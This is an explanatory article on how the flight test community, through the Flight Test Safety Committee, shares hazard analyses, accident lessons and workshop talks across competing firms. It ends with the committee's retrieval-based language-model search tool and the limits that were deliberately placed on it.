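# How the flight test community shares safety lessons, and whether AI developers could do the same

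## What is there to share in flight testing, and who shares it?

Flight testing means flying a new or modified aircraft to find out how it behaves and to show that it meets its requirements. The companies that do most of it compete for the same customers, yet their test pilots and flight test engineers have long told one another what went wrong in the air. Since 1994 a volunteer body, the Flight Test Safety Committee, has organised much of that exchange in North America. The companies that train the most capable AI models are also rivals and also have failures to compare. Whether they could adopt a similar arrangement depends first on what flight testers share and who shares it.

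### Rare hazards, common tests

A test programme starts with a first flight and gradually extends the conditions in which the aircraft is flown. Stuart Rogerson, a test pilot at Textron Aviation, is the current chairman of the Flight Test Safety Committee. According to the biography the committee publishes, he flew the prototype of Textron's Longitude business jet on its first flight and through all the initial stall, stability and control, and envelope expansion testing. In stall tests, the crew slows the aircraft until the wing no longer produces enough lift. Stability and control tests show whether the aircraft steadies itself after a disturbance and responds predictably to the controls. In envelope expansion, the crew flies a little faster, higher or slower each time, until it has covered the whole range in which customers may fly.

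Aircraft manufacturers have much less freedom over what they test than over what they design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certifies civil aircraft against numbered rules, and every maker of a light helicopter has to satisfy the same rule on airspeed indicators. So competing firms fly much the same manoeuvres and expose their crews to much the same hazards, although any one firm will seldom have an accident from a given hazard.

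Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose a hazard causes an accident, or nearly does, once in fifty programmes, and a company runs a new programme every five years. Relying only on its own experience, the company would wait 250 years, on average, to learn about the hazard. Fifteen such companies that pooled their experience would encounter it about every seventeen years. The real rates surely vary by hazard, but one company's history is a small sample in any case.

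Flight testing has so few accidents to learn from that near misses, events that could have caused an accident but did not, become valuable. An accident brings official investigators and usually a public report, but people outside the company involved may never hear about a near miss. FlightGlobal's *US Flight Test Safety Committee is spreading the word on risk reduction*, an interview from about 2004 with Mark Hussey, then the committee's chairman, opens with a near miss. An Australian test pilot got into a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and make it worse. He escaped by remembering a lesson from a committee workshop a few weeks earlier. The story doesn't include the pilot's name, the aircraft or the date, so it illustrates what the committee hopes for but is weaker evidence that the sharing works.

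### How testers write a hazard down

The standard document is the test hazard analysis (THA), a written record of one hazard of a planned test, with its causes, its effects and the measures that reduce the risk. The US Air Force's version, for which the Flight Test Safety Committee's *The Air Force Flight Test Center Test Safety Review Process* is a guide, has six parts:

- the hazard, which must belong to this particular test and not to flying in general
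- its causes
- its effect, meaning the mishap that everyone wants to avoid, such as a death or the loss of the aircraft
- minimising procedures, which keep a cause from producing the hazard
- corrective actions, which keep the hazard, once it has appeared, from becoming a mishap
- remarks

The team also rates severity on a four-step scale, from negligible to catastrophic, and probability on a five-step scale, from improbable to frequent. *From THA to Real-Time Monitoring* (Macedo and Cardoso Júnior, 2024) describes the method as widely used in flight testing and traces it to the "bowtie" technique, named after the shape of its diagram. Causes converge on the hazard from one side, consequences spread out on the other, and barriers cut the lines between them.

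A simple example is record 370 in the shared database that NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, used to host. It covers one thing that can go wrong when a crew checks a helicopter's airspeed and height readings by towing a sensor called a trailing bomb. The crew makes a series of runs at constant speed and compares the sensor's readings with the helicopter's own.

| Field | Entry in record 370 |
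|---|---|
| Certification rule | 27.1323, airspeed indicating system |
| Discipline | Pitot-statics (measuring speed and height from air pressure) |
| Manoeuvre | Constant-speed runs, level, climbing and descending, with the sensor in tow |
| Aircraft | Helicopters with turboprop or piston engines, with people aboard |
| Hazard | The towed device separates from the aircraft |
| Cause | Somebody releases it by accident |
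| Measures that lower the probability | Both pilots go over the cargo-release switches before engine start; the pilot not flying makes the release safe after take-off; designers place the switch away from common ones and require two actions to work it |
| Measure that lowers the severity | Keep away from populated areas |
| Corrective action | Find the point of impact and, if possible and appropriate, land and give help |
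| Risk level | Low, from probability and severity together |

Record 371 covers the same manoeuvre and hazard under a neighbouring rule, on static pressure systems. It lists three causes, while record 370 lists one. Two of them are that the cable can fail, so somebody should inspect it and its attachment points before the flight, and that the bomb can strike the ground or an obstacle, so the crew should set a minimum altitude. The records don't name companies, so outsiders can't tell whether two firms wrote them or one firm wrote both on different days. A team with only record 370 would find nothing about the cable.

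There is more know-how to share about more dangerous tests. Under another rule, a helicopter must remain controllable when it flies sideways and backwards at up to 17 knots. Record 376 rates that test as high risk and lists precautions for it. The first is to fly in winds of 5 knots or less, because a gust near the limit of control could be enough to lose the aircraft. The others are to start with the directions expected to be benign, change direction in steps of 30 degrees, increase speed in steps of 5 knots, and have a fire crew on station that already knows the plan. Sharing these precautions would help a competitor's crew without directly helping the competitor sell helicopters.

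Manufacturers produce this kind of material anyway. An FAA order requires the agency's own flight test crews to list the tests, identify the hazards and their consequences, estimate probabilities, and decide on mitigations and emergency procedures. A company that tests under authority delegated by the FAA must have a procedure that complies with the same order. Sharing a hazard analysis therefore takes little extra writing, though it may require a good deal of legal review.

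### Knowledge that one person holds

A hazard analysis still covers only the hazards somebody has thought of. In the Air Force's process, people who know that type of test but are not on the test team review the whole package. For a medium-risk or high-risk test, they usually meet the project's manager and pilot and go through the plan page by page, which can take a few hours or several days. They then assign a risk level. A colonel can approve a low-risk or medium-risk test, but a high-risk test needs a general's approval. The reviewers may also add precautions from their own experience, so the result depends partly on what they remember.

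Dave Houle, a founding member of the Flight Test Safety Committee, remembered a great deal about past tests and kept the records. His colleague Pete Donath recalled in the committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact* (2020) that before a test campaign, Houle would drop a tall stack of folders on a colleague's desk, mention an accident, and advise the colleague to study what had gone wrong and what had gone right. This worked well for people who worked near Houle, but other companies did not have it. His own company would have lost it when he died if Donath had not then edited the files for publication.

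New companies also lack experience. Hussey told FlightGlobal that start-ups such as Cirrus, Safire and Adam Aircraft had no "grey beards" but as much to lose as anyone, and that a question from one of them would often bring 14 or 15 replies. One firm asked about an FAA requirement to fit a spin parachute, which pulls an aircraft out of a spin when the controls cannot. Respondents pointed out that no such requirement existed, but many still recommended a parachute and advised on how to install it. A newcomer could have learned from the regulations that the parachute was not required, but would not have found this advice there.

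### The societies and the committee

The people who answer these questions mostly know one another through professional societies. The Society of Experimental Test Pilots (SETP) dates from 1955. Young engineers on Boeing's 737 programme founded the Society of Flight Test Engineers (SFTE) in 1968 to improve communication among members across the industry. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) is the broader US society for aerospace engineers.

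Flight testers held safety workshops before there was a committee to run them. *Flight Test Safety Workshop Locations*, from the Society of Experimental Test Pilots (SETP), lists 80 people at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, in 1980 and 90 at the same place in 1981. The next entry is for 1996, when 150 people met at a hotel in Lancaster, California. It is unclear why the workshops stopped. Attendance had risen, the list does not explain the gap, and the workshop programmes in SETP's *Past Symposium Programs* go back only to 2001. Perhaps no standing body was responsible for organising a third. Members of SETP, SFTE and AIAA formed the Flight Test Safety Committee in November 1994 and the workshops resumed in 1996, which is consistent with that guess but does not prove it.

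According to Hussey, the committee achieved little until about mid-2000, when General Electric and other backers helped it set up teleconferences. After that, it could hold a monthly call among test pilots from the large manufacturers, government agencies and the armed forces.

The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Charter* (2021) sets out a mission to promote flight test safety and to keep improving the profession's communication and coordination. The committee has four objectives: to enable the sharing of data, lessons and recommended practices; to promote safety through education; to maintain an online repository that anyone may use; and to de-identify the data so that nothing in it reflects on contributors' past actions, incidents or accidents. An apparently older statement of purpose, which the Society of Experimental Test Pilots still publishes, provided for a computerised database open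 only to "members and member organizations". De-identification matters more now that contributors have to assume any stranger can read the material.

The Flight Test Safety Committee has no general membership, only directors, who must belong to SETP or SFTE, serve five-year terms and receive no pay unless the board authorises it. They come from competing firms. The letterhead of the committee's *NTSB Recommendations A-12-59/A-12-60/A-12-61* (2014), a letter to the federal accident investigators, listed directors from Boeing and Airbus, and from Gulfstream and Bombardier.

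Sources differ on the maximum number of directors. In his talk to the 2026 workshop, the Flight Test Safety Committee's *FTSW Chair Update*, Rogerson gave the charter's limit as 12. But the board raised that limit from 12 to 15 in October 2015, and an earlier list on the committee's *Board of Directors* page, also under Rogerson, had 14 names. He was probably quoting the old limit, unless the committee has amended the charter since 2021.

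The charter also commits the board to try to include at least one person active in the FAA and one in NASA. In 2026 the board had liaisons from both agencies and from SFTE. The FAA's liaison, Addison Tower, manages flight safety for the agency's 65 certification flight testers. He has the same worries as the manufacturers' safety officers, but he works for their regulator.

The committee legally belongs to the SETP Foundation, a non-profit that issued its charter and controls the workshops' finances. SETP's staff do the secretary's and treasurer's work. Rogerson told the 2026 workshop that the small surplus from these events was the committee's only income. The committee now pays one contractor to maintain its search software, because the work had become too much to ask of a volunteer. The chairmanship also depends on goodwill, and Rogerson described finding a successor as the hardest part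 of the job.

The Flight Test Safety Committee's charter gives it no power to investigate accidents, compel companies to report them, or enforce practices. The nearest thing to a sanction is the board's power to remove the committee's own directors, for reasons that include an egregious violation of standard flight test safety practices. After a Gulfstream test aircraft crashed in 2011, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, asked the committee to work with the FAA on operating guidance for manufacturers. The committee reported in 2014 that it had written to the manufacturers to ask for their best practices, and that the FAA had declined to co-author the letter. A manufacturer could ignore such a request without formal penalty. Even a willing test department might fail to get its material past the company's lawyers, which Hussey had called the hardest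 part ten years earlier.

### Four channels

The committee can provide places for sharing. The most visible is its annual workshop, which Rogerson calls the committee's most important product. Testers there describe their own programmes and mistakes to a room that includes competitors. The shared database holds test hazard analyses like those for the trailing bomb. NASA and the FAA opened it in 2007. It later went offline, and in 2026 the committee made the records available again through its own search tool.

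Houle's folders became the accident archive, which the committee put online in 2020. Its eight indexed volumes contain roughly 3,000 pages of investigation reports, clippings and handwritten notes on accidents from 1929 to 2011, including the 1935 crash of the prototype B-17 bomber at Wright Field. The archive covers notable accidents and identifies them openly, so it can include details that de-identification would remove from a hazard analysis. It has much less on near misses.

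The Manufacturers Flight Test Council, by contrast, is closed. The flight test leaders of competing aircraft makers use it to compare problems and data, and only some of the results are shared outside the council. In spring 2026 the committee posted one of these, the council's list of standard cockpit calls for test crews, on its website.

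## What happens at the workshops, and why do companies speak there?

The committee's 2026 workshop lasted two days in Fort Worth, Texas. According to the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Workshop Presentation Program* (2026), Eric Kinney of the FAA spent the first morning teaching crew resource management, which covers how a crew divides its work and how its members warn one another. In the afternoon, attendees visited Bell's research centre. The second day had ten half-hour talks, two panel discussions and an awards dinner. Tom Currie of Bell chaired the morning and Hervé Jammayrac of Airbus chaired the afternoon. Aircraft makers gave five of the ten talks, and the others came from a university, a test pilot school, two smaller firms and the Manufacturers Flight Test Council.

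### One talk, from abstract to video

Would-be speakers first send the Flight Test Safety Committee an abstract. Under its call for the 2025 *European Flight Test Safety Workshop*, each speaker had 25 minutes, plus five for questions. Speakers didn't have to write a paper, because the committee publishes no proceedings. That saves them work and probably makes legal review easier, since their lawyers have only slides to check. The committee gets plenty of offers. In 2025 it received 19 for the single day of talks in North America, and one speaker had to talk during lunch.

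The speaker's employer also has to agree. In this step, which former chairman Mark Hussey called the proprietary release, the company's lawyers check that the talk reveals nothing the company wants to keep private. The committee can't overrule them. A talk about a new tool is presumably easier to release than one about a failure, and the talk that won the prize for best presentation at Fort Worth was about a tool.

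Christopher Caps and Dulnath Wijayratne of Boeing described a new cockpit display for test pilots. The session's chairman complained while introducing them that such displays usually sit off to one side and are badly made (Flight Test Safety Committee, *Custom Flight Test Display* recording). *Flight test insights go real time* (Boeing, 2025) describes the company's alternative, VERA. A dedicated computer takes data from the aircraft's test instruments and draws the picture for the manoeuvre on one of the existing outboard screens, replacing the normal flight display.

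The display is meant to reduce repeat flying. Norris explains in *Boeing Improves 777-9 Flight-Test Execution With New Pilot Display* that test pilots must hit very precise conditions on a tight schedule and often have to repeat the difficult ones. Boeing expected the first version to raise its commercial division's success rate to 85 per cent, and later versions to bring it close to 98 per cent. Each avoided repeat saves money and spares the crew another exposure to any hazard in the test.

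Boeing published those figures in September 2025, eight months before the workshop. The Society of Experimental Test Pilots' *2026 NW Symposium Program* (2026) also lists Caps with the same talk. So Boeing revealed little at Fort Worth that was still secret. The audience heard about the first deployments and could question people who had worked on them.

Some of the exchange happens outside the talks. After a break in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Tutorial Flight Test Crew Resource Management Part 2*, Kinney said he would "steal" something a colleague had just told him over coffee about how outside pressures affect a tester's thinking. The committee's *Tutorial First Flight Anomalies of First Article Aircraft* consists largely of testers' own stories about what goes wrong on first flights, and its presenters said that people had kept sending them more.

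Attendees may not record anything, but the committee films the talks and posts the videos approved for public release. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *FTSW Fort Worth Presentations* (2026) has the whole Fort Worth programme except a talk by Steve Wicklund on a safety action group within Boeing's test organisation. It also has a talk by Jeff Canclini, president of the flight test engineers' society SFTE, who was not on the printed programme and probably filled Wicklund's slot. The committee gives no reason for the change, so it can't be counted as a case of lawyers stopping a talk.

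Software then transcribes each video, which makes the videos searchable, but nobody corrects the transcripts. When the committee's chairman, Stuart Rogerson of Textron Aviation, introduces himself in a 2026 speech, he appears in the transcript as Stuart Archerston of "Orca Tech and Aviation", so a search for his employer would miss that line.

### Talks about accidents

None of the ten titles at Fort Worth mentions a particular accident. The European workshop six months earlier, in Trieste, was different. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Workshop Presentation Program* (2025), three of the eleven talks on the second day are about accidents:

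- Giuseppe Segreto of Leonardo spoke about an accident with the company's AW109S Trekker helicopter during its development.
- Giorgio Filippoli and Beniamino Perri of Milan's Politecnico spoke about an accident with an electrically powered demonstrator during automated test flights.
- Rogerson went through the official US report on a flight test accident with a C208B, a utility aircraft of a type that Textron makes.

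The Flight Test Safety Committee has released videos of some talks, including the Milan one. A near miss is a better test of openness, because a company has less to hide once investigators have published a report, as they did on the C208B. At an earlier workshop, Terry Pearce, then at Bombardier, spoke about what his team had learned after an aircraft unintentionally touched the runway during a single-engine take-off. The talk's title appears in an old programme that the committee keeps online.

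Speakers also pass on other companies' methods. Canclini had just visited Embraer, the Brazilian manufacturer, when he spoke at Fort Worth. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test in Complex Domain The Human Performance Challenge*, he says that Embraer's test conductor runs automated manoeuvres while the pilot watches for danger, and that Boeing had also given talks about automated manoeuvres.

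### What people take home

Rogerson closed his 2026 speech much as he had closed the previous one, by asking attendees to take the lessons back to their employers. He also wanted them to show the videos to colleagues who had not attended. Pearce, who now works for Honda Aircraft, told the 2025 workshop that he had asked speakers for permission to use their talks inside his company, and that they usually agreed.

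Bell normally holds a safety day each year for everyone in flight operations. In 2026 there were four flight test conferences in the Dallas–Fort Worth area, so Currie asked everyone to attend one and report back. The committee has also tried to find out what people learn. It ran a short survey on the basics of test safety in its newsletter before the 2025 workshop, and planned to repeat it afterwards and compare the answers.

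For the Australian test pilot in Hussey's interview with FlightGlobal, the lesson "flashed through his mind" during the oscillation, when a pilot has only seconds to act. A document in a database would not have helped unless he had already read and remembered it. Hearing a lesson in a talk can make it memorable enough to recall that quickly.

But the story comes from the chairman of the body that ran the workshop, and nobody can check which lesson it was or whether the pilot's ordinary training would have saved him anyway. FlightGlobal's copy of the interview is undated. It probably dates from the early or middle 2000s, because Hussey describes changes "since around mid-2000" and mentions Safire and Adam Aircraft as start-ups with questions about flight testing.

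### Between workshops

One editor, Mark Jones Jr., produces the Flight Test Safety Committee's newsletter, *Flight Test Safety Fact*, and asks readers to pin it up in the break room. It stopped for five months in 2025 because of changes in his life, he wrote on the committee's website. The podcast, *On Condition*, has more than 70 episodes, mostly conversations with experienced testers. When Rogerson asked for a show of hands at Fort Worth, more people knew the podcast than the newsletter.

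The professional societies also hold their own symposia, with some of the same speakers. The Society of Experimental Test Pilots (SETP) has held symposia since 1955. Ziko and von Salis (2024), in *Review of the 53rd European Symposium of test pilots in Lucerne*, counted more than 180 participants. Smaller regional meetings take place between the symposia. At the regional meeting where Boeing presented its display, a Gulfstream pilot spoke about the path to the G400's first flight. SETP's *2026 EC Program* (2026) includes a talk on a ground test that ended in a Class A mishap, the US military's most serious category.

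The test pilot schools have their own group under the committee. They hold regular calls to compare the risks of teaching flight testing, which differ from those a manufacturer faces because the person flying the test is a student.

Lessons from talks are only advice, but the Society of Flight Test Engineers (SFTE) is trying to turn some of them into written recommended practices and to recognise organisations that meet them. It launched this programme at Trieste, and its *Message from the President* names the US Air Force's 412th Test Wing as the first organisation recognised. According to SFTE's *SFTE Engagement at Flight Test Safety Workshop*, Canclini used part of his talk at Fort Worth to argue for spreading the programme across the industry. This is a small start, and there is no evidence so far that a commercial manufacturer will let a professional society assess it.

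### Who attends

The workshops are small, with an average attendance of about 133 from 1996 to 2019, based on figures published by the Society of Experimental Test Pilots. The largest, in Maryland in 1997, drew 240 people. Attendance fell below 100 in only three years. The lowest figure was 55 in 2013, during a round of automatic US federal spending cuts known as sequestration, presumably because many government testers couldn't travel. By 2019 attendance had risen to 178, the highest since 1997.

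SETP gives no attendance figures for the workshops since 2022, so it isn't clear whether turnout recovered after the pandemic. SETP's list has no workshop for 2020 or 2021, but the Flight Test Safety Committee's list has a virtual one for each year.

*Displaying Aircraft* (Reisinger, 2012) traces the European workshop series to a fatal accident on 29 November 2006, when the test pilot Gérard Guillaumaud died while demonstrating a Grob SPn, a light jet. According to the Flight Test Safety Committee's *5th European Flight Test Safety Workshop*, his fiancée, Heidi Biermeier, later founded a European flight test safety award. The first European workshop took place in London in 2007, and others followed every year until 2015. There have been two since then, in London in 2022 and Trieste in 2025, and Rogerson hopes for another in 2028. The North American workshop still meets every year.

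People don't need to belong to any of the societies to attend. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *2025 European Flight Test Safety Workshop* page also describes that year's North American event as open to the public, with advance registration. So speakers can't assume that everyone in the room is a fellow tester.

### What attendees agree to

Because outsiders can come, the committee sets terms. Pearce went through them at the start of the 2025 workshop, and anyone who opens a video on the committee's website, such as Canclini's *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Flight Test Safety*, has to accept the written version. The committee asks attendees and viewers to:

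- treat what they hear as background material and not as a corporate release
- do their utmost to protect the reputations of the speakers and their organisations
- contact the speaker or the company before using the material in a story or another presentation, so that they understand it in its proper context
- use nothing in a press release or article without the authors' written consent

Pearce added the ban on recording, and told the audience that they were there for a professional exchange and not to criticise.

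"Background" here means that a tester may learn from a talk and change a test plan accordingly, but may not present it as the official position of the speaker's company. If an engineer admits that a team misjudged a take-off, a competitor can use the lesson, but its sales staff are not supposed to use the admission.

The stated penalty for breaking the terms is exclusion from future workshops and from the recordings, and it can apply to the offender's organisation too. This deters test departments, which would lose access to everyone else's lessons. The profession is also small (a typical workshop draws 133 people), so others would hear about the breach. The penalty would do little to deter a journalist who needs one quotation or a lawyer preparing one lawsuit.

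Some other safety reporting systems have legal protection, which limits what authorities or courts may do with a report. The workshop committee can set terms only for the people who attend. Its terms would not prevent a court from ordering a company to hand over its slides, or the FAA from following up on something one of its employees heard. FAA employees do attend, and one of them taught the 2026 tutorial. A company that lets its people speak therefore relies on the audience to follow the terms voluntarily and on its own lawyers to judge what is safe to say.

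### Why they speak anyway

Companies have an obvious interest in listening, since their own crews fly the dangerous tests, but it is harder to explain why they speak. The committee's rules would not stop a company from sending people every year to take notes and never contribute.

Companies speak partly because they get feedback in return. The start-ups in Hussey's account got their many replies only because they revealed their plans. Speakers also get comments from specialists their own company doesn't employ.

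The remaining reasons have more to do with testers' personal ties than with their companies. Many testers trained at the same few schools and later changed employers. Addison Tower, the FAA's liaison to the Flight Test Safety Committee, graduated from the US Air Force's test pilot school and later worked on its staff, according to the committee's biography. *Safety Management In A Fly by wire world* introduces Huff as a former commander of the Navy's school who joined Gulfstream in 2012 as aviation safety manager. Pearce moved from Bombardier to Honda, both of which make business jets. A tester who keeps quiet about a hazard may be keeping it from a former classmate or from a crew he will later join.

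Speaking also earns respect. The 2025 Dave Houle prize for best presentation went to two Gulfstream testers for a talk on making single-engine approach tests safer. Bombardier, one of Gulfstream's main competitors, sponsored the prize. Pearce, who had publicly described a runway contact, won the lifetime achievement award in 2026, according to the Flight Test Safety Committee's list of winners.

Testers may also want allies against their own managers. Hussey said that test pilots at small firms sometimes faced more pressure to cut corners, and that hearing how others had stood up to a vice-president could help them do the same. Some twenty years later, Kevin Switick's talk at Fort Worth still offered tips for preventing a mishap caused by "PM pressure" (PM presumably means programme manager). A tester under such pressure can use a competitor's bad experience as an argument, which is more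 persuasive if the competitor has described it in public.

The evidence for these motives is indirect and comes mostly from people who already believe in sharing, but the motives fit the large number of submissions better than commercial ones alone would. If the main reasons are personal, though, they affect who volunteers to speak much more than what lawyers will let speakers say.

### What they hold back

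Hussey told FlightGlobal that the hardest part was getting the release through companies' legal offices. He argued to the lawyers that testers wanted the information so badly that it would get out anyway, so companies might as well sponsor its release. He also made fun of the usual disguise, saying everyone could work out who "a large American airframe manufacturer" might be. With so few firms in the industry, colleagues can often recognise a de-identified company from the aircraft and the test.

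The lawyers have reasonable grounds for caution. A description of how a team solved a control problem may contain design data that a competitor would want. If a company has publicly described a hazard and a customer's aircraft later crashes because of it, the victims' lawyers can argue that the company knew about it. A frank talk could also hurt the programme's image, because manufacturers take orders for an aircraft while they are still testing it, and buyers could hear about a bad day in the test programme. The committee acknowledges in its own terms that talks may "reflect negatively on an overall program".

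*Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, the first talk of the day at Fort Worth, presented a method for classifying the occasions when a pilot has to step in because automation or an unforeseen situation has reduced the safety margin. The speaker, Robert Joslin, a professor at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and a former FAA scientist, argued that the usual reporting systems record pilots' errors but have no standard way to record their rescues. When flight testers have to step in, he said, the story may only be told at the bar or noted in a comment on a form. He also said that people in the audience were already experimenting with artificial intelligence in aircraft, and that he knew they couldn't disclose it there.

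Joslin needed a large set of incident reports to try out his scale. He had no access to reports from flight tests, because many were proprietary or still identified the people and companies involved. Instead, he used voluntary reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA, and assumed they were a reasonable substitute.

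## What happened to the shared hazard database?

Joslin couldn't have tested his rating scale on the flight testers' own Flight Test Safety Database (FTSDB) either, because its hazard analyses leave out what went wrong in earlier tests. The database received few new records in its later years. When it returned in 2026 through SAFETY NET, the committee's search tool, it held only the old ones.

### Two government projects become one

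The Flight Test Safety Committee's charter, printed in the programme for its *Flight Test Safety Workshop 2004* (2004), already committed it to develop and maintain a database, but in the end two government agencies did the work.

In 1997, the FAA issued a risk management order for its certification test flights, and in 2001 it set up a database for internal use. Meanwhile, NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California had begun discussing with flight testers how to make information about known hazards and precautions easier for them to access. According to NASA's announcement of the website's opening, its safety office paid for the initial work as a research project, and the FAA soon joined and shared the cost of the site.

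Bart Henwood, who managed the project for NASA, said the shared database hadn't been created earlier because no organisation had committed the time and resources. Rod Huete, an FAA test pilot, said many safety programmes and their databases had been available only to the organisations that developed them. He believed a general database could have prevented many accidents. The announcement doesn't identify any of those accidents, so nobody can check his claim against the records.

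NASA initially hired the National Test Pilot School in Mojave, California, to fill the database. The school asked FAA certification offices and civil aircraft manufacturers for their flight test safety data. The project reviewed the industry data before adding it, to protect the companies' proprietary interests. Later, the database depended on testers sending in records without being asked.

The website opened on 16 April 2007 with hazards for the manoeuvres in Part 25 of the US regulations, which covers large transport aircraft. The helicopter records described earlier fall under Part 27, so the collection must have grown after the opening. If the record numbers run in sequence, the collection eventually had at least 376 entries. Users could search by keyword or other parameters and save the results. The data were in the public domain and had no regulatory force.

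NASA hoped the database would eventually help testers avoid repeating close calls and accidents, but it excluded specific references to those events. The announcement gives no reason. The most likely reason is that details of an event would have identified the company and led manufacturers to stop contributing. Without those references, users can't distinguish a precaution that somebody thought of in a meeting from one that a crew learned from a crash, so a team that is short of time can't tell which would be more dangerous to skip.

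A user could look for the missing accidents in Dave Houle's archive, but a reader's letter in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact 25-03* (2025) points out that Houle's accident spreadsheet has been out of use since 2011 and covers mainly US accidents. The letter also mentions the Flight Safety Foundation's worldwide database, which relies partly on its users to maintain it and isn't always up to date.

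### What a record leaves to the user

Record 376, on flying a helicopter sideways and backwards, is one of the more detailed examples. The hazard is that the pilot runs out of control authority near the limit, and the main measure against it is to approach the limit gradually. The recommended 30-degree steps give 12 directions, so a crew that flew each one at 5, 10, 15 and finally 17 knots would have 48 test points.

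The record's 5-knot wind limit is as large as one of the speed steps. A helicopter moving at 15 knots into a 5-knot wind has an airspeed of 20 knots, already beyond the speed the crew is working up to. The team therefore has to measure the wind where the helicopter is flying and allow for it, or set a stricter limit.

The team also has to work out which directions are benign, since that depends on the helicopter's design, and decide how much control the pilot must have left before trying the next step. Two competent teams could start from the same record and write different test plans. Henwood called the collection "a professional's database" because someone with training has to apply the data to a specific aircraft and test.

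Risk levels are even harder to transfer. Taylor Oxford manages testing for an electric aircraft project at the Honda Research Institute. In his 2025 workshop talk, *Simplifying the Test Hazard Analysis*, he noted that under the Air Force's definitions the loss of an uncrewed aircraft worth less than $2.5 million can't count as catastrophic. Losing one could put a start-up out of business. His team therefore considers the business's reputation and people outside its property as well as the crew and the aircraft.

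The team doesn't put numbers on probability, because the aircraft may fly only a hundred hours, too few to estimate the odds of very rare events. Ben Luther, who wrote a doctorate on risk in flight testing, makes a related objection in a letter to the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact 25-01* (2025). He argues that a valid subjective probability needs the opinions of some 30 knowledgeable people, and says he has yet to see such rigour in flight testing. A "low" or "high" in another team's record is therefore best read as that team's opinion about its own aircraft.

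When Oxford's team could still open the database, it did so only after thinking about the hazards itself. The team first brings the system's designers together to brainstorm, even if it did a similar test a few weeks before. Then it does its research, which includes accident reports and its own earlier tests. This order makes sense because a team that begins with someone else's list may stop looking when it reaches the end, and a new kind of aircraft will have hazards that nobody has listed.

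### A long decline

By 2014 new records were arriving only slowly. In August 2020 the Flight Test Safety Committee warned in its newsletter that the database would be down for extended maintenance. In November 2023 Oxford appealed for contributions in the committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact 23-11* (2023) and said the database had languished for the past few years.

He had searched the database for "battery" because he wanted help with electric aircraft. The search returned records about stall chutes, the parachutes that bring a test aircraft's nose down if the controls can't get it out of a stall. The hazard was that the chute might fail to deploy, and one of the measures was to have fully charged batteries. That advice is sensible for stall tests, but it didn't help him with a battery that drives a propeller.

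Oxford then gave a 20-minute pitch to a council of flight testers from electric aircraft companies. They agreed that a shared database would be useful, but a few doubted that their companies would let them share material that might be proprietary. He had more success with Jen Uchida, then president of the Society of Flight Test Engineers (SFTE), who submitted some hazard analyses from an electric aircraft project.

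By then the procedure for submitting a record was as follows:

1. The tester registered on the NASA website.
2. The tester entered the hazard analysis in a form.
3. Other testers reviewed it, which could take a few weeks.
4. If it passed, it joined the database.

Oxford called the process fairly simple, but the newsletter's editor added a note that parts of the database might not be fully functional. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's recording of his 2026 talk, the committee's chairman, Stuart Rogerson, said the database had been stagnant for years and the interface for new records had been broken for much longer than he would have liked.

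Uchida's records may have been lost. Rogerson told the same audience that he didn't think the collection contained anything on electric aviation, although it was an exact copy of what NASA had hosted. Perhaps her records never passed review, the form failed, or Rogerson overlooked them. If they were lost, the appeal's one known success added nothing to the database.

The site closed because of security requirements. Rogerson explained in *FTSW Greensboro Welcome Chairman Comments* (2025) that the FAA paid for the database and NASA managed it, so it had to meet the government's cybersecurity rules. The software was so old that upgrading it was almost impossible. He called the closure a huge loss and advised testers to ask one another directly in the meantime.

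The Flight Test Safety Committee announced the database's closure in March or April 2025, though the site may have stopped working some months before. The committee's notice, *Flight Test Safety Database Offline*, is undated and says only that the database needs major updates and has no timeline for its return. On the committee's *New Podcast Episode EP 69* page, the notice appears between podcast episodes 64 and 65. The committee's *Dave Houle Flight Test Accident Archive* page dates episode 63 to February 2025 and episode 65 to April. In May 2026 Rogerson put the closure about a year and a half earlier, which would be around November 2024, but in the January 2025 newsletter he still hoped to connect a language model to the database and mentioned no closure.

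### How SAFETY NET works

The committee decided not to rebuild the old website. Ryan Bowers, a volunteer on its AI subcommittee, had been working on a tool to search the papers and video transcripts on the committee's own site, and the committee released that tool first, apparently in December 2025. About two months before the May 2026 workshop, Rogerson gave Bowers a copy of the hazard records, which the committee had obtained with the FAA's involvement. By the workshop, Bowers had a version in testing.

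Both tools rest on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. Left to itself, such a model may invent things or repeat whatever it absorbed from the internet. The committee therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first finds relevant text in a chosen collection and then gives that text to the model to work from. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Safety Committee announces Paper Database Search Tool* describes the steps for the paper tool:

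1. The software cuts every document into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way.
3. It finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question.
4. It combines these passages with the question and the earlier conversation, and the model writes an answer from them.

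Searching by meaning should avoid the problem Oxford had with "battery", so someone who asks about fires in electric propulsion systems should no longer get a record about a stall chute simply because both involve batteries. It won't help with hazards that nobody has written up.

The hazard tool has stricter rules than the paper tool. It returns each old record unchanged, including the odd formatting from the NASA site, and explains why the record may be relevant. If it finds nothing, it has to tell the user. It doesn't merge similar records, so a search for mid-air collisions should bring up every relevant record separately. It doesn't write new hazard analyses either. Rogerson presented all this at the workshop in a scripted dialogue with HAL 9000, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which HAL refused his request for a new analysis.

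Rogerson gave two reasons for the ban. A new analysis could contain subtle errors that would be critical in a test, and writing one is part of the thinking he wants testers to do themselves. He did not rule out relaxing the ban as the models improve. The ban seems right for now, because a tester can compare an old record with the planned test but would find it much harder to notice a precaution missing from a fluent new analysis.

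The committee also accepts different kinds of mistake from the two tools. It keeps the paper tool's definition of relevance fairly narrow to avoid misleading people. It broadened the hazard tool's instructions because Rogerson thinks it is easier to discard an irrelevant hazard than to think of a missing one.

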